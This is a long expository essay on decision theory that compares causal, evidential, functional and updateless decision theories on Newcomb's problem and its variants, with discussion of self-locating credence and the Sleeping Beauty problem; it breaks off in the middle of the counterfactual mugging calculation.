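# Precommitment and uncertainty about being a simulated instance: functional decision theory and its causal and evidential rivals

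## Newcomb's problem, its variants and the question of which instance you are

Decision theory studies how an agent with given beliefs and preferences should choose. Its main theories agree about ordinary choices but disagree about a small number of invented cases, most of which involve a predictor, someone who forecasts what the agent will do and sets the payoffs accordingly. Newcomb's problem is the best known of these cases. William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California, devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first analysis in 1969.

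In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes (two-boxing) or only box B (one-boxing). Earlier, a predictor with a record of 99% accuracy forecast her choice. It put $1,000,000 in box B if it forecast one-boxing, left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing, and then went away. The agent knows all this. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses these figures and lets dollars stand for utility, so $2,000 is worth exactly twice as much to the agent as $1,000.

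| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people split about evenly over which answer is right. Philosophers still disagree. In a 2020 survey, 39.0% favored taking both boxes and 31.2% favored taking one.

The problem does not specify how the predictor reaches 99% accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for a mental model of the agent, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. If the predictor uses a detailed simulation, it forecasts the choice by running the agent's whole deliberation, including her reasoning about being simulated. The deliberation then happens twice, once in the simulation and once in front of the real boxes, and each run is an instance of the agent's decision process. The simulated instance needs the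 same evidence as the real one, or the forecast is unreliable. For example, if a sign on the simulated wall read "you are the simulation", the simulated agent could take one box while the real agent, seeing no sign, took two.

If the predictor modelled you by running your reasoning, how can you tell whether you are the modelled instance or the one facing the actual boxes, and should the answer change your choice? The question doesn't arise if the predictor relied on something else, such as your genes or the behaviour of similar people, because then there is only one instance. Decision theorists who accept that there are two instances still disagree about whether it matters which one you are.

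### The causal and evidential rules

Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) are the two standard theories, and both are rules for maximising expected utility. The agent takes each possible outcome, weights its utility by how probable it is if she does the act, adds up the results, and does the act with the highest total:

> EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) · U(o)

Here a is an act, the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, U(o) is the utility of o, and x is everything the agent has observed. The hooked arrow stands for the "if" in "if I did a, the outcome would be o". Evidential and causal theorists disagree about how to read that "if". The philosopher James Joyce, who proved a general theorem about such rules in 1999, held that the two camps share an account of value but disagree about the standpoint from which an agent should assess her acts.

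Evidential theorists read the "if" as ordinary conditional probability. The agent supposes that she has just learned that she does a, updates her beliefs on that news, and asks how good the world then looks:

> EDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | ACT = a, OBS = x)

E is the expectation under her own probabilities, V is the utility of whatever outcome occurs, and ACT and OBS stand for her act and her observations. Causal theorists want her to suppose that she intervenes:

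> CDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

The do operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The agent starts from a model of what causes what, directly sets her act to a, recomputes everything the act affects, and leaves all other probabilities unchanged. This removes any correlation between the act and its causes.

To see how the two readings differ, suppose an agent can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If you condition on her having picked up the $1, you might well conclude that she had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby who is buying $1 bills for $1,000. If you intervene, you ask what would happen if she took the $1 and her surroundings stayed the same, and she would end up $99 poorer than if she had taken the $100. The two formulas give the same number whenever everything that correlates with the act does so because the act causes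 it. Newcomb's problem does not meet this condition, because the contents of box B correlate with the agent's choice but are not caused by it.

An EDT agent therefore compares the following sums:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print the one-boxing figure as $999,000 in their EDT calculation, but give the correct $990,000 a few pages later.) This depends very little on the predictor being so accurate. With a predictor who is right 80% of the time, the expected payoffs are $800,000 for one-boxing and $201,000 for two-boxing, and one-boxing stays ahead for any accuracy above 50.05%. The calculation does require the agent to give each act a nonzero probability beforehand. If she were already certain that she would take both boxes, she could not condition on taking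 one, because conditional probability is undefined for an event of probability zero.

For the CDT agent, write p for the probability that box B is full. The box is not downstream of her act, so p is the same under either intervention:

- One-boxing: p × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever p is, so the CDT agent takes both boxes. She and the predictor can both foresee this choice, so her p should be about 0.01. She then expects $11,000 from two-boxing and believes that one-boxing would bring her $10,000. The EDT agent also expects $11,000 from two-boxing, but believes that a two-boxer would have got $990,000 by one-boxing.

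A friend who could see into box B would advise taking both boxes, whatever it contained. Yet agents who follow that advice mostly get $1,000, while those who ignore it mostly get $1,000,000. Joyce's explanation is that the predictor rewards irrationality: two-boxers make the best of a poor set of options, while one-boxers have a better set but forgo $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds only to what the agent will choose, not to how she reaches that choice, so any agent can get the million by predictably taking one box. They defend functional decision theory, on which the agent evaluates the possible outputs of her decision function, the mathematical function that her reasoning computes from beliefs, goals and observations to an action. The causal argument for taking both boxes also assumes that the agent's choice has no effect on what is in box B. A CDT agent who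 thinks she may be the predictor's simulation can therefore take one box, because the simulation's choice does affect the contents.

### Four related problems

In Gary Drescher's version, both boxes are transparent. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only box B on seeing both boxes full. She sees that both are full. Should she leave the $1,000 in the other box?

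In Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a woman is dying in the desert when a driver pulls up. The driver will take her to the city only if she will withdraw $1,000 on arrival and hand it over. Nobody can make her pay once she is there, but the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. Now that she has reached the city, should she pay?

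Yudkowsky and Soares call the hitchhiker and transparent-box cases precisely equivalent, and the payoffs support this. If death in the desert counts as zero, a hitchhiker who gets a lift and pays ends up with $999,000, and one who gets a lift and keeps her money ends up with $1,000,000. Adding $1,000 to all three figures gives the payoffs of the transparent boxes: $1,000 for an agent who finds box B empty and takes box A, $1,000,000 for taking only box B when both are full, and $1,001,000 for taking both. Some philosophers would still pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect this is due to the framing, since refusing to pay the driver means betraying someone who saved your life, while taking both boxes doesn't feel like a betrayal.

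In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, unable to communicate, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator nothing. Both know that they reason alike, from the same considerations. David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that this is a version of Newcomb's problem, and the table above fits it if "the twin cooperates" replaces "box B is full". The dilemma has no predictor, and it stipulates that the agent's reasoning is run twice, whereas in Newcomb's problem the second run is a guess about the predictor's method. A simulation inside a predictor might care about the money the embodied agent will win, but each twin gains only from her own payment.

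The smoking lesion problem, from Brian Skyrms, uses the same numbers as Newcomb's problem but has no second reasoner. In its imaginary world, smoking is correlated with a fatal cancer but does not cause it. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and, 99% of the time, also causes the cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and escaping the cancer at $1,000,000, and she must decide whether to smoke without knowing whether she has the lesion. Allan Gibbard and William Harper observed that Newcomb's problem becomes this one if smoking replaces two-boxing and survival replaces a full box. However, the lesion contains no model of the agent, and anyone who wants to take one box and also to smoke has to explain why that difference matters. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the case badly confused because it requires an agent who chooses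 without knowing her own desires, and they discuss it only for its place in the literature.

### Policies and commitments

The transparent boxes and the hitchhiker complicate the standard problem because the agent has already seen something by the time she chooses. The predictor is therefore forecasting her policy, a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every observation she might make. In the standard problem there is only one thing to observe, so choosing a policy amounts to choosing an act. With transparent boxes, she might see box B full or empty and can respond to each in two ways, which makes four deterministic policies: always take one box, always take both, take one only if box B is full, or take one only if it is empty. A policy can also mix actions, for instance by one-boxing with probability 0.7. Nozick ruled this out in the original problem by stipulating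 that the predictor leaves box B empty if it forecasts a random choice.

The ex ante optimal policy is the one with the highest expected utility before any observation. Unless otherwise noted, that expected utility is computed by conditioning on the policy, as EDT conditions on an act. In the standard Newcomb problem, the ex ante optimal policy is one-boxing, with an expected payoff of $990,000 against $11,000 for two-boxing. In the transparent version, an agent judging ex ante compares four policies, while an agent who has seen that both boxes are full compares only two acts, and two-boxing pays $1,000 more. The act that looks better after the observation may not belong to the policy that looked best before it.

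One way to close such a gap is a binding precommitment, a step that removes or penalises the option of acting otherwise later. Suppose the hitchhiker could sign a contract in the desert that costs her $5,000 if she reaches the city and does not pay the driver. She would then have to choose between losing $1,000 and losing $5,000, and she would pay. A promise or a sincere resolution is not binding, because it doesn't change how much she would lose by paying or refusing. Yudkowsky and Soares note that CDT and EDT agents would both do better in the desert if they could bind themselves. Whether an agent with no contract should act as though she had signed one is much more contentious.

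### Self-locating credence

The question of which instance you are calls for a different sort of probability, self-locating credence, which is the probability an agent gives to being one particular instance among several that she cannot tell apart. John Perry's amnesiac, a standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs*, shows how this uncertainty can remain when the other facts are known. Rudolf Lingens has lost his memory and is lost in the Stanford library, where he reads a biography of Lingens and a detailed account of the library. He can take in every fact he reads and still not know that he is the man in the biography or that he is in that library. Similarly, an agent can know exactly how the predictor works, including that it simulates her, and still not know whether she is the simulated instance.

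Philosophers test rules for such credences on the Sleeping Beauty problem. *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) introduced it to the journals under that name. Researchers put you to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. If it lands Heads, they wake you once, on Monday. If it lands Tails, they wake you on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each waking, they give you a drug that makes you forget it. When you first wake, how confident should you be that the coin landed Heads?

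One answer is 1/2. You already knew that the coin was fair and that you would wake up, so waking gives you no new information about the coin. The other answer is 1/3. If the researchers repeated the experiment many times, about a third of all the wakings would be Heads-wakings, and you have no reason to think this one is special. People who give these answers are called halfers and thirders, and their rules are called halfing and thirding. Thirding weights a possible world by the number of instances it contains, while halfing keeps each world's original probability and divides it among the instances in that world.

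Elga argued for 1/3 without appealing to repetition. When you wake, you are in one of three predicaments: Heads and Monday, Tails and Monday, or Tails and Tuesday. If you learned that the coin had landed Tails, you should find the two Tails predicaments equally likely, because they feel the same and the same facts about the world hold in both. If you learned instead that it was Monday, your credence in Heads should be 1/2, because the researchers could just as well toss the coin that night, after the first waking, and 1/2 is the right credence in Heads for a fair coin that hasn't been tossed yet. So Heads and Monday is as likely as Tails and Monday. All three are then equally likely, and Heads gets 1/3.

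Both answers have counterintuitive consequences. Elga accepted that your credence in Heads drops from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on Monday, although you have learned nothing new about the world and your mind has worked properly throughout. He attributed the change to the current day becoming relevant to how the coin landed once the experiment began. David Lewis (2001) replied that the credence stays at 1/2, which leaves 1/4 for each of the Tails predicaments. But a halfer who then learns that it is Monday and updates in the usual way must raise the probability of Heads to 1/2 ÷ 3/4, or 2/3, even if nobody has tossed the coin yet. In *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, Bostrom (2006) described opinion as split between these two camps and rejected both in favour of a hybrid.

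In Newcomb's problem, thirders and halfers agree if the predictor always runs exactly one simulation. Every possible world then contains two instances of the agent, and both camps give a credence of 1/2 to being the simulated one. They disagree when the number of instances depends on something the agent does not know. Suppose the predictor tosses a fair coin. On Tails it runs one simulation, and on Heads it runs none and predicts from a questionnaire that the agent filled in years ago. A thirder in front of the boxes gives probability 1/3 to being the simulation, and a halfer gives it 1/4.

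## Functional decision theory: choosing what the decision function outputs

An agent who follows functional decision theory asks what her decision function should output, and she counts the consequences of that output everywhere the function runs. She therefore doesn't need to work out whether she is the simulated instance or the one facing the real boxes. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) illustrates this reasoning with the twin prisoner's dilemma. The agent reasons that her twin will defect if her algorithm outputs "defect" and cooperate if it outputs "cooperate", because the twin runs a close approximation of the same algorithm. She prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so she cooperates. An agent who follows causal decision theory treats her twin's choice as fixed and defects.

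### Subjunctive dependence

FDT rests on a relation that Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. If two calculators on opposite sides of the globe both compute 6288 + 1048 and you see one display 7336, you can be fairly sure the other does too, even though no signal passes between them and their designs may differ. Both displays depend on the value of the same sum. In general, when two systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each depends subjunctively on that function. The possibility of error, such as a cosmic ray flipping a digit in one calculator, weakens this link but doesn't remove it, so each display is still good evidence about the other.

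Two calculators working out the same sum would agree even if they shared no history. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of calculators on different sides of the universe, built by species that discovered arithmetic independently. Causal dependence is a special case of this subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris copies down what a calculator shows, her note depends on the sum too. Mere correlation doesn't count, because changing one thing needn't change the other. If the calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happened to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would have left the Tokyo one pink.

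In Newcomb's problem, the predictor takes the place of the second calculator. It doesn't have to run the agent's decision function, so long as it accurately represents what that function outputs. The smoking lesion problem contains no such representation, so an FDT agent treats the link between the lesion and smoking as she would treat the colour of the calculators.

### The formula

A CDT agent intervenes on her physical act. An FDT agent intervenes on the output of her decision function:

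> FDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

As before, V is the utility of the outcome and x is what the agent has observed. P is her probability distribution, and G is a graph of what depends on what. A CDT agent's graph has only causal arrows, while an FDT agent's graph also has variables for the values of mathematical functions, with arrows to whatever in the world depends on them. One of these variables, FDT(P, G, x), is the output of the calculation she is doing. She can have a variable for the output without knowing its value, and a theorem Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows how to build a data structure that contains an accurate description of itself, so this need not be circular.

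The FDT formula also handles observations differently from the CDT formula. The CDT formula has "OBS = x" after the bar, so the agent revises her probabilities on what she has seen. The FDT formula leaves out this condition, and what the agent sees instead determines which variable she intervenes on. If she sees x, she sets the output for input x, and if she had seen y, she would have set the output for input y. Decision theorists call a theory updateless if its agents choose by their prior probabilities, without revising them on the present observation.

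In the standard Newcomb problem, the agent observes nothing before choosing. Changing the decision function's output changes both the act and the probable forecast, so the FDT agent calculates the same expected payoffs as the EDT agent, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, and takes one box. The two theories recommend different acts in the smoking lesion problem. Yudkowsky and Soares use two decision functions for this case, one for people whose lesion makes them love smoking and one for people without the lesion, who mildly dislike it. The agent can't tell which function she runs, and she has the lesion with probability p. If the smoking-lover's function outputs "smoke", she gains $1,000 in the cases where that function controls her body, and her chance of cancer stays the same. Smoking is therefore better by p × $1,000, so the FDT agent smokes.

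### The transparent boxes, step by step

When the boxes are transparent, the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing both boxes full. CDT and EDT agents who see two full boxes update on what they see, compare $1,001,000 for taking both with $1,000,000 for taking one, and take both.

The FDT agent's graph has two variables for her decision function: F(full), its output when she sees box B full, and F(empty), its output when she sees it empty. The prediction determines what she sees, and so which variable determines her action. She sees a full box, so she intervenes on F(full). She leaves F(empty) alone and assigns probability q to taking both boxes if she were to see box B empty.

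Suppose F(full) is one-boxing. With probability 0.99 the predictor forecasts this correctly and fills the box, and the agent takes $1,000,000. With probability 0.01 it forecasts wrongly and leaves the box empty. The agent then sees an empty box, so F(empty) determines what she does, and she takes the $1,000 in box A with probability q.

Now suppose F(full) is two-boxing. With probability 0.99 the predictor forecasts this correctly and leaves the box empty, so the agent again gets $1,000 with probability q. With probability 0.01 it wrongly fills the box, and she takes $1,001,000. The two sums are:

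- One-boxing on "full": 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q
- Two-boxing on "full": 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

(Yudkowsky and Soares misprint the $10,010 as "$110,00".) Leaving $1,000 beside an empty box gains the agent nothing, so q should be 1, which gives an expected $990,010 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. One-boxing leads by at least $979,010 whatever the value of q. The FDT agent therefore takes only box B, even though she can see that both boxes are full.

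She must not also revise her probabilities when she sees the full box. Yudkowsky and Soares include the condition "OBS = full" in their printed expression for this case, but their calculation ignores it. If they had applied it, only the worlds with a full box would have remained, and the comparison would again have been between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) make the general point that an agent who chooses a rule but still conditions on her observation doesn't get the benefit of choosing the rule.

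### "(Maybe) implemented by my body"

Yudkowsky and Soares also describe the calculation from the agent's point of view. Her current thoughts are the procedure she runs on seeing a full box. The predictor is predicting this procedure, which she describes as "(maybe) implemented by my body". The "maybe" is odd, because she is standing in front of a full box and her body seems to be running the procedure right now.

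The agent is working out what the procedure for a full box should output, and whether her body ever runs it depends on the answer. If the procedure outputs two-boxing, the predictor probably leaves the box empty. Her body then sees an empty box and runs the procedure for that case instead, so the full-box procedure is used only in the predictor's forecast. Within the procedure, seeing a full box doesn't establish that her body is running it, because the predictor considers the same input when making the forecast.

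This resembles a self-locating credence, because the agent doesn't assume that her present reasoning is happening in a body in front of real boxes. But her sums contain no probability of being the predictor's model. They do contain the probability that her body runs the full-box procedure, which follows from the output she is considering and is 0.99 in the one-boxing sum and 0.01 in the two-boxing sum. An agent with a self-locating credence starts with some probability of being the simulation, and works out what her act would achieve if she were the simulation and if she were not. The FDT agent changes the model's output and the body's act together, so she doesn't need to separate the two cases.

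The number of simulations therefore does not affect her choice. Suppose the predictor ran a thousand of them and was no more accurate than before. An agent who spread her credence evenly over the instances would be almost certain that she was simulated, but both FDT sums would stay the same. They would also stay the same if the predictor used notes on scratch paper and there was no simulated instance that she could be.

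A numerical example of the difference is the case where a coin toss determines whether the predictor uses a simulation (Tails) or an old questionnaire (Heads). Thirders and halfers disagree about how likely the agent is to be the simulation, but an FDT agent doesn't need to settle this. She weights Heads and Tails by their prior chances, 1/2 each. If the simulation is 99% accurate and the old questionnaire doesn't depend on her present decision function, one-boxing is better by $979,000 on Tails and worse by $1,000 on Heads, so it is better by $489,000 on average.

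An FDT agent can still be uncertain about which decision function she computes. In the smoking lesion problem, p was the probability that one decision function rather than another controlled the agent's body. This differs from a self-locating credence, which is about which instance of a single function she is.

Some defenders of FDT take the "maybe" more literally. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong, writing as dxu, argued that a person who receives a blackmail letter could be real or a hypothetical version of herself, and that her decision whether to pay determines which. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz replied in *On Functional Decision Theory* that he is sure he is the real version of himself, and that nothing he can do would make him merely hypothetical. He understood the idea behind the argument but denied that it was relevant to rational choice. The FDT calculation doesn't depend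 on dxu's claim. It requires only that the agent compare outputs across all the situations the prior allows, and Schwarz disputes that she should.

### Why a separate precommitment adds nothing

Suppose that before the prediction an agent can make a binding precommitment to take only box B if she finds it full. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that an agent who does so has expected winnings of $990,010. She has a 99% chance of getting $1,000,000, and in the remaining 1% of cases she finds box B empty and can take the $1,000. Without the precommitment, CDT and EDT agents expect $11,000, so they would pay up to $979,010 for it.

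The FDT agent reaches the same two figures without any commitment. When she evaluates one-boxing as the value of F(full), she already includes everything a commitment would have changed, namely the predictor's forecast and therefore what she finds in the box. Signing would change neither her act nor the forecast, so she would pay nothing for the chance to sign. She also doesn't need to know about the problem in advance, whereas a CDT agent has to bind herself before the predictor makes its forecast.

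FDT agents don't always refuse to pay blackmailers. In Yudkowsky and Soares's mechanical blackmail case, a blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless she sends $1,000 within a day. He starts it only if he predicts that she would pay. Suppose he wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the people who would refuse. A policy of refusing then costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, while a policy of paying costs $1,000, since people who would pay always get blackmailed. The FDT agent therefore refuses, even after she has been blackmailed. If the error rate rises above 0.1%, paying costs less on average, so she pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as an example of a rate at which she would pay, which must be a slip for 0.11%.) An agent who made a binding commitment in advance, with the same probabilities, would choose the same way in both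 cases.

### Supposing an impossible output

Each of these calculations compares two outputs of the same function on the same input, but a function can logically have only one output for each input. If F(full) is one-boxing, supposing that it is two-boxing is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Philosophers call this counterpossible reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that FDT requires it, and they regard the lack of a satisfactory account of it as the theory's main drawback compared with CDT. They wanted an operator that makes a logical sentence true and works out the consequences, but they didn't know how to define one. The formula therefore takes as input the graph G, which already records those consequences.

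The agent could try to avoid the problem by asking what would happen if she used a different decision function, which is possible. But the predictor forecasts the output of the function she actually uses. For the contents of the box to change, she would have to suppose that the predictor treats her actual function as though it behaved like the other one, which brings back the impossible supposition.

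They also point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. (The conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two.) The comparison is limited because nobody knows whether the conjecture is true, whereas an FDT agent who has worked out that she will take one box must still evaluate two-boxing, knowing that the supposition is false.

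Schwarz, who had refereed the paper for a philosophy journal, thinks that no good model of such suppositions exists. When mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime, they accept whatever follows, including a contradiction. By that standard, if FDT recommended two-boxing, box B would be empty and would also contain $1,000,000 and a round square. He also doubts that the resulting numbers are probabilities, because a coherent person who is certain of basic arithmetic must also be certain of everything that follows from it, including that the supposition is false. If the numbers are not probabilities, that would undermine Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that Joyce's theorem about expected utility applies to FDT.

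Schwarz also asks whether the agent may hold FDT's outputs in other problems fixed when it supposes a different output in this one. If those outputs change too, the agent might choose an act in this problem because of the benefits of a different act in another problem.

He suggests replacing the impossible supposition with an ordinary one, since there could easily be such an agent: "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem." This seems to be enough for the transparent boxes, because a predictor who studied a different kind of agent would have made a different forecast. It is less clear that it is enough for the twin prisoner's dilemma, because my twin could have stayed the same even if I had been a different kind of agent. To get cooperation, the supposition has to carry over to the twin, either because our dispositions are correlated, which is an evidential reason, or because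 we compute the same function, which brings back the impossible supposition.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT agents do no better. A CDT agent who imagines taking a different number of boxes while holding the prediction fixed supposes that her act changes but her decision function doesn't. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. Schwarz rejects the comparison. When he considers what would happen if you took one box, he imagines that your decision function outputs one-boxing and that the predictor made a mistake, which any imperfect predictor can do. His point seems right for the 99% predictor. But if the problem stipulates that the predictor cannot err, the CDT agent's scenario contradicts it.

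The decision theory researcher Abram Demski gave another reply in comments on the philosopher William MacAskill's essay *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He noted that CDT agents also take their causal graph as given, so both theories need an account of where the graph comes from. He argued that a robot playing against an exact copy of itself might find it easier to infer that it controls the copy than that the two computations are causally independent. On the coherence worry, he pointed to logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims without being certain of everything that follows from what one knows. But he conceded that so far this method gives only something like EDT's conditional probabilities for logical claims, not an account of what would follow if a false claim were true.

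CDT still has an advantage in how its inputs can be learned, as defenders of FDT partly admit. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Pearl has given a compelling account of how to learn causal structure from observation and experiment, and that nobody has done this for other kinds of subjunctive dependence. MacDermott and colleagues describe how a CDT agent could in principle get the numbers she needs by finding similar agents in the same problem, assigning them acts at random in a way the predictor could not have foreseen, and recording how they fare. They know of no experiment, even in principle, from which an FDT agent could learn what would happen if a function had a different output, and they call this FDT's epistemic problem. Demski's reply shows that CDT also takes its graph as an input, but the reply doesn't describe such an experiment.

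### Which systems compute the same function?

An FDT agent also has to know which things in the world depend on her decision function, and a predictor can be accurate without representing that function. MacAskill imagines one predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Another predictor paints the transparent box green because green is the agent's favourite colour and she will struggle to leave the box behind. An FDT agent would treat these predictions as merely correlated with her choice and take both boxes. MacAskill objects that the intuition in favour of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

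Demski accepts that FDT agents might two-box in some of these cases, and he doesn't think this is obviously a mistake. He adds that nationality may not be a mere correlation either. Suppose 10% of Scots take both boxes because of a fairy tale they read as children, and you are one of them. If your decision function had given a different output, those 10% might also have chosen differently, which could have slightly changed the forecast. So MacAskill's examples count against FDT only for someone who wants to take one box no matter how the predictor works.

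MacAskill's deeper objection is that there may be no fact about which function a physical system computes. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. The calculator computes the negative of each sum if the minus sign means the same thing there as here, but it computes exactly what ours does if the meaning is reversed, even though the machine is physically the same in both cases. An FDT agent facing a predictor's simulation might therefore take one box on one interpretation of the simulation's outputs and both boxes on another.

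Defenders answer that the label doesn't matter so long as you can work out one output from the other. You can predict what their calculator will show from what ours shows, whatever the minus sign means abroad. Similarly, suppose your twin's program is yours translated into a programming language that swaps capital and small letters. You can prove that the translation never changes what a program does. If you suppose that your program outputs "cooperate", you can deduce that your twin's does too, without deciding whether the two programs are "really" the same.

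This reply works well for exact copies and exact translations. It doesn't settle the case of a predictor with a rough model of you, because nobody can prove that a rough model will match you on this occasion. Too many systems may also count as matches. On most accounts of computation, a physical system runs many different algorithms at once, since its physical states can be mapped onto the steps of a program in many ways. MacAskill suggests that some part of the US economy might happen to match FDT's algorithm, in which case an FDT agent would have to imagine the economy changing with her choice. Demski agrees that a satisfactory account must not have this result, and he regards finding one as a major open problem. He also thinks that everyone needs such an account, because questions about which instance you might be, or which systems are conscious, seem to depend on it.

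MacAskill also objects that FDT is discontinuous. If a physical process causes both a tendency to take one box and money to be in box B, an FDT agent treats the case like the smoking lesion and takes both boxes. If instead someone looks at the process, sees from it that the agent will take one box, and fills box B for that reason, the agent presumably takes one box. The first case can be turned into the second through a series of small steps, each making the process slightly more like a predictor, so at some step a tiny physical change must switch FDT's recommendation.

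Demski replies that every theory of expected utility has such switches. If one act is worth 0.999 and another 1, a tiny change can reverse their order, and a small change in a coin's bias can reverse the order for a CDT agent who is unsure which of two causal structures she faces. An FDT agent can handle uncertainty about dependence in the same way. Suppose she gives probability c to a 99% accurate forecast that depends on her decision function, and the remaining probability to box contents that don't depend on it. One-boxing is then better by $980,000c − $1,000. This advantage shrinks smoothly as c falls and disappears when c is about 0.1%, so she loses almost nothing by choosing wrongly near that point.

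This answers the complaint only if there is a fact about whether the process depends on her function, so that c can be the probability she gives it. MacAskill believes there is no such fact, in which case it is unclear what c measures. The charge of discontinuity therefore depends on his charge of indeterminacy, which is the more serious of the two.

By 2026, some critics had concluded that FDT gives no verdict in any case. They argue that every FDT calculation depends on what would follow from an impossible output, and that without an account of what would follow, the calculation cannot be done, even in Newcomb's problem, unless the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent. They also reject the obvious repair, which is to evaluate one-boxing by how well you would expect to do if you learned that your algorithm outputs it. That repair makes the theory evidential and brings back the advice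 not to smoke in the lesion problem, because learning that your algorithm outputs "smoke" would be a sign that you have the lesion.

The charge is too strong for exact copies and provable translations, where the agent can derive what the other system does from what she does. For rougher predictors, it is largely right about where the verdict comes from. The formula returns a definite answer once it is given a graph, but the theorist decides to draw an arrow from the decision function to the prediction and none to the lesion. Soares and Levinstein concede that a full specification of FDT needs a theory of logical counterfactuals and a measure of how similar two algorithms are. They leave both to future work because they consider FDT's verdicts clear enough in the cases they discuss.

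### Separating rules from logical dependence

These objections don't affect every FDT verdict equally. MacDermott and colleagues show why by splitting FDT into two parts that a theory could adopt separately. They start from an ordinary causal graph and add a variable for the mechanism behind each of the existing variables. The mechanism behind a decision is the agent's decision rule, in other words her policy. The forecast depends on this rule, and so does the act. They write an FDT agent's calculation as an intervention on the rule:

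> choose the rule d that maximises E(U | do(RULE = d))

U is her utility. The formula doesn't condition on what she has observed, so she is updateless, meaning she chooses a rule without revising her probabilities in light of her present observation. She also uses a graph whose arrows stand for logical dependence, so changing how her source code behaves changes how it behaves everywhere, including in her twin. In a graph of physical causes, the shared source code is only a common cause of the two agents' rules, so changing one agent's rule doesn't change the other's.

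An agent can be updateless without believing in logical dependence, or the reverse. MacDermott and colleagues work out what each combination does:

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, both full | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CDT | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| EDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| FDT with updating | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
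| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

Updateless CDT takes one box in the transparent problem without appealing to logic. The agent's rule physically influences the predictor's forecast, so an ordinary causal graph already has the arrow that the calculation needs. Schwarz's worries about impossible suppositions and MacAskill's reversed-sign calculators therefore don't affect the $990,010 figure, which depends on evaluating rules from a standpoint before the observation. Anyone who thinks the agent should take both boxes has to object to this standpoint, as MacAskill does with a case called Bomb, in which following the best rule means knowingly burning to death.

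In the twin prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, being updateless makes no difference, because neither twin observes anything before she chooses. Updateless CDT therefore defects, just as CDT does. Cooperation requires either logical dependence, with all its difficulties, or evidential reasoning. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. It matches FDT in every column of the table, needs only ordinary conditional probabilities, and seems to differ from FDT only in disputed problems such as the smoking lesion.

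Under their formula, the agent chooses her whole rule, whereas under the formula that Yudkowsky and Soares print, she chooses only the output for the observation she has actually made. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the whole-rule version, and say that as far as they can tell the two differ only in multi-agent problems. Soares and Levinstein trace the idea to Wei Dai's updateless decision theory of 2009, and describe FDT as a generalisation of it.

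## Updateless decision theory: choosing a whole policy before observing anything

An agent who follows updateless decision theory (UDT) ranks her policies by expected utility under her prior probabilities, then does what the best policy prescribes for the observation she has made. Wei Dai set out the theory on LessWrong on 13 August 2009, although according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* his post did not yet use the name. Five months earlier, Vladimir Nesov had posted a problem there that became the theory's standard illustration.

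### Counterfactual mugging

In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a predictor you trust to be honest tells you that it tossed a fair coin and is asking you for $100 because the coin landed tails. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails. You had never heard of this arrangement, and you will never meet the predictor again. You must decide whether to pay.

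If the predictor never errs, the two policies have these values before the toss:

- Pay when asked: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950
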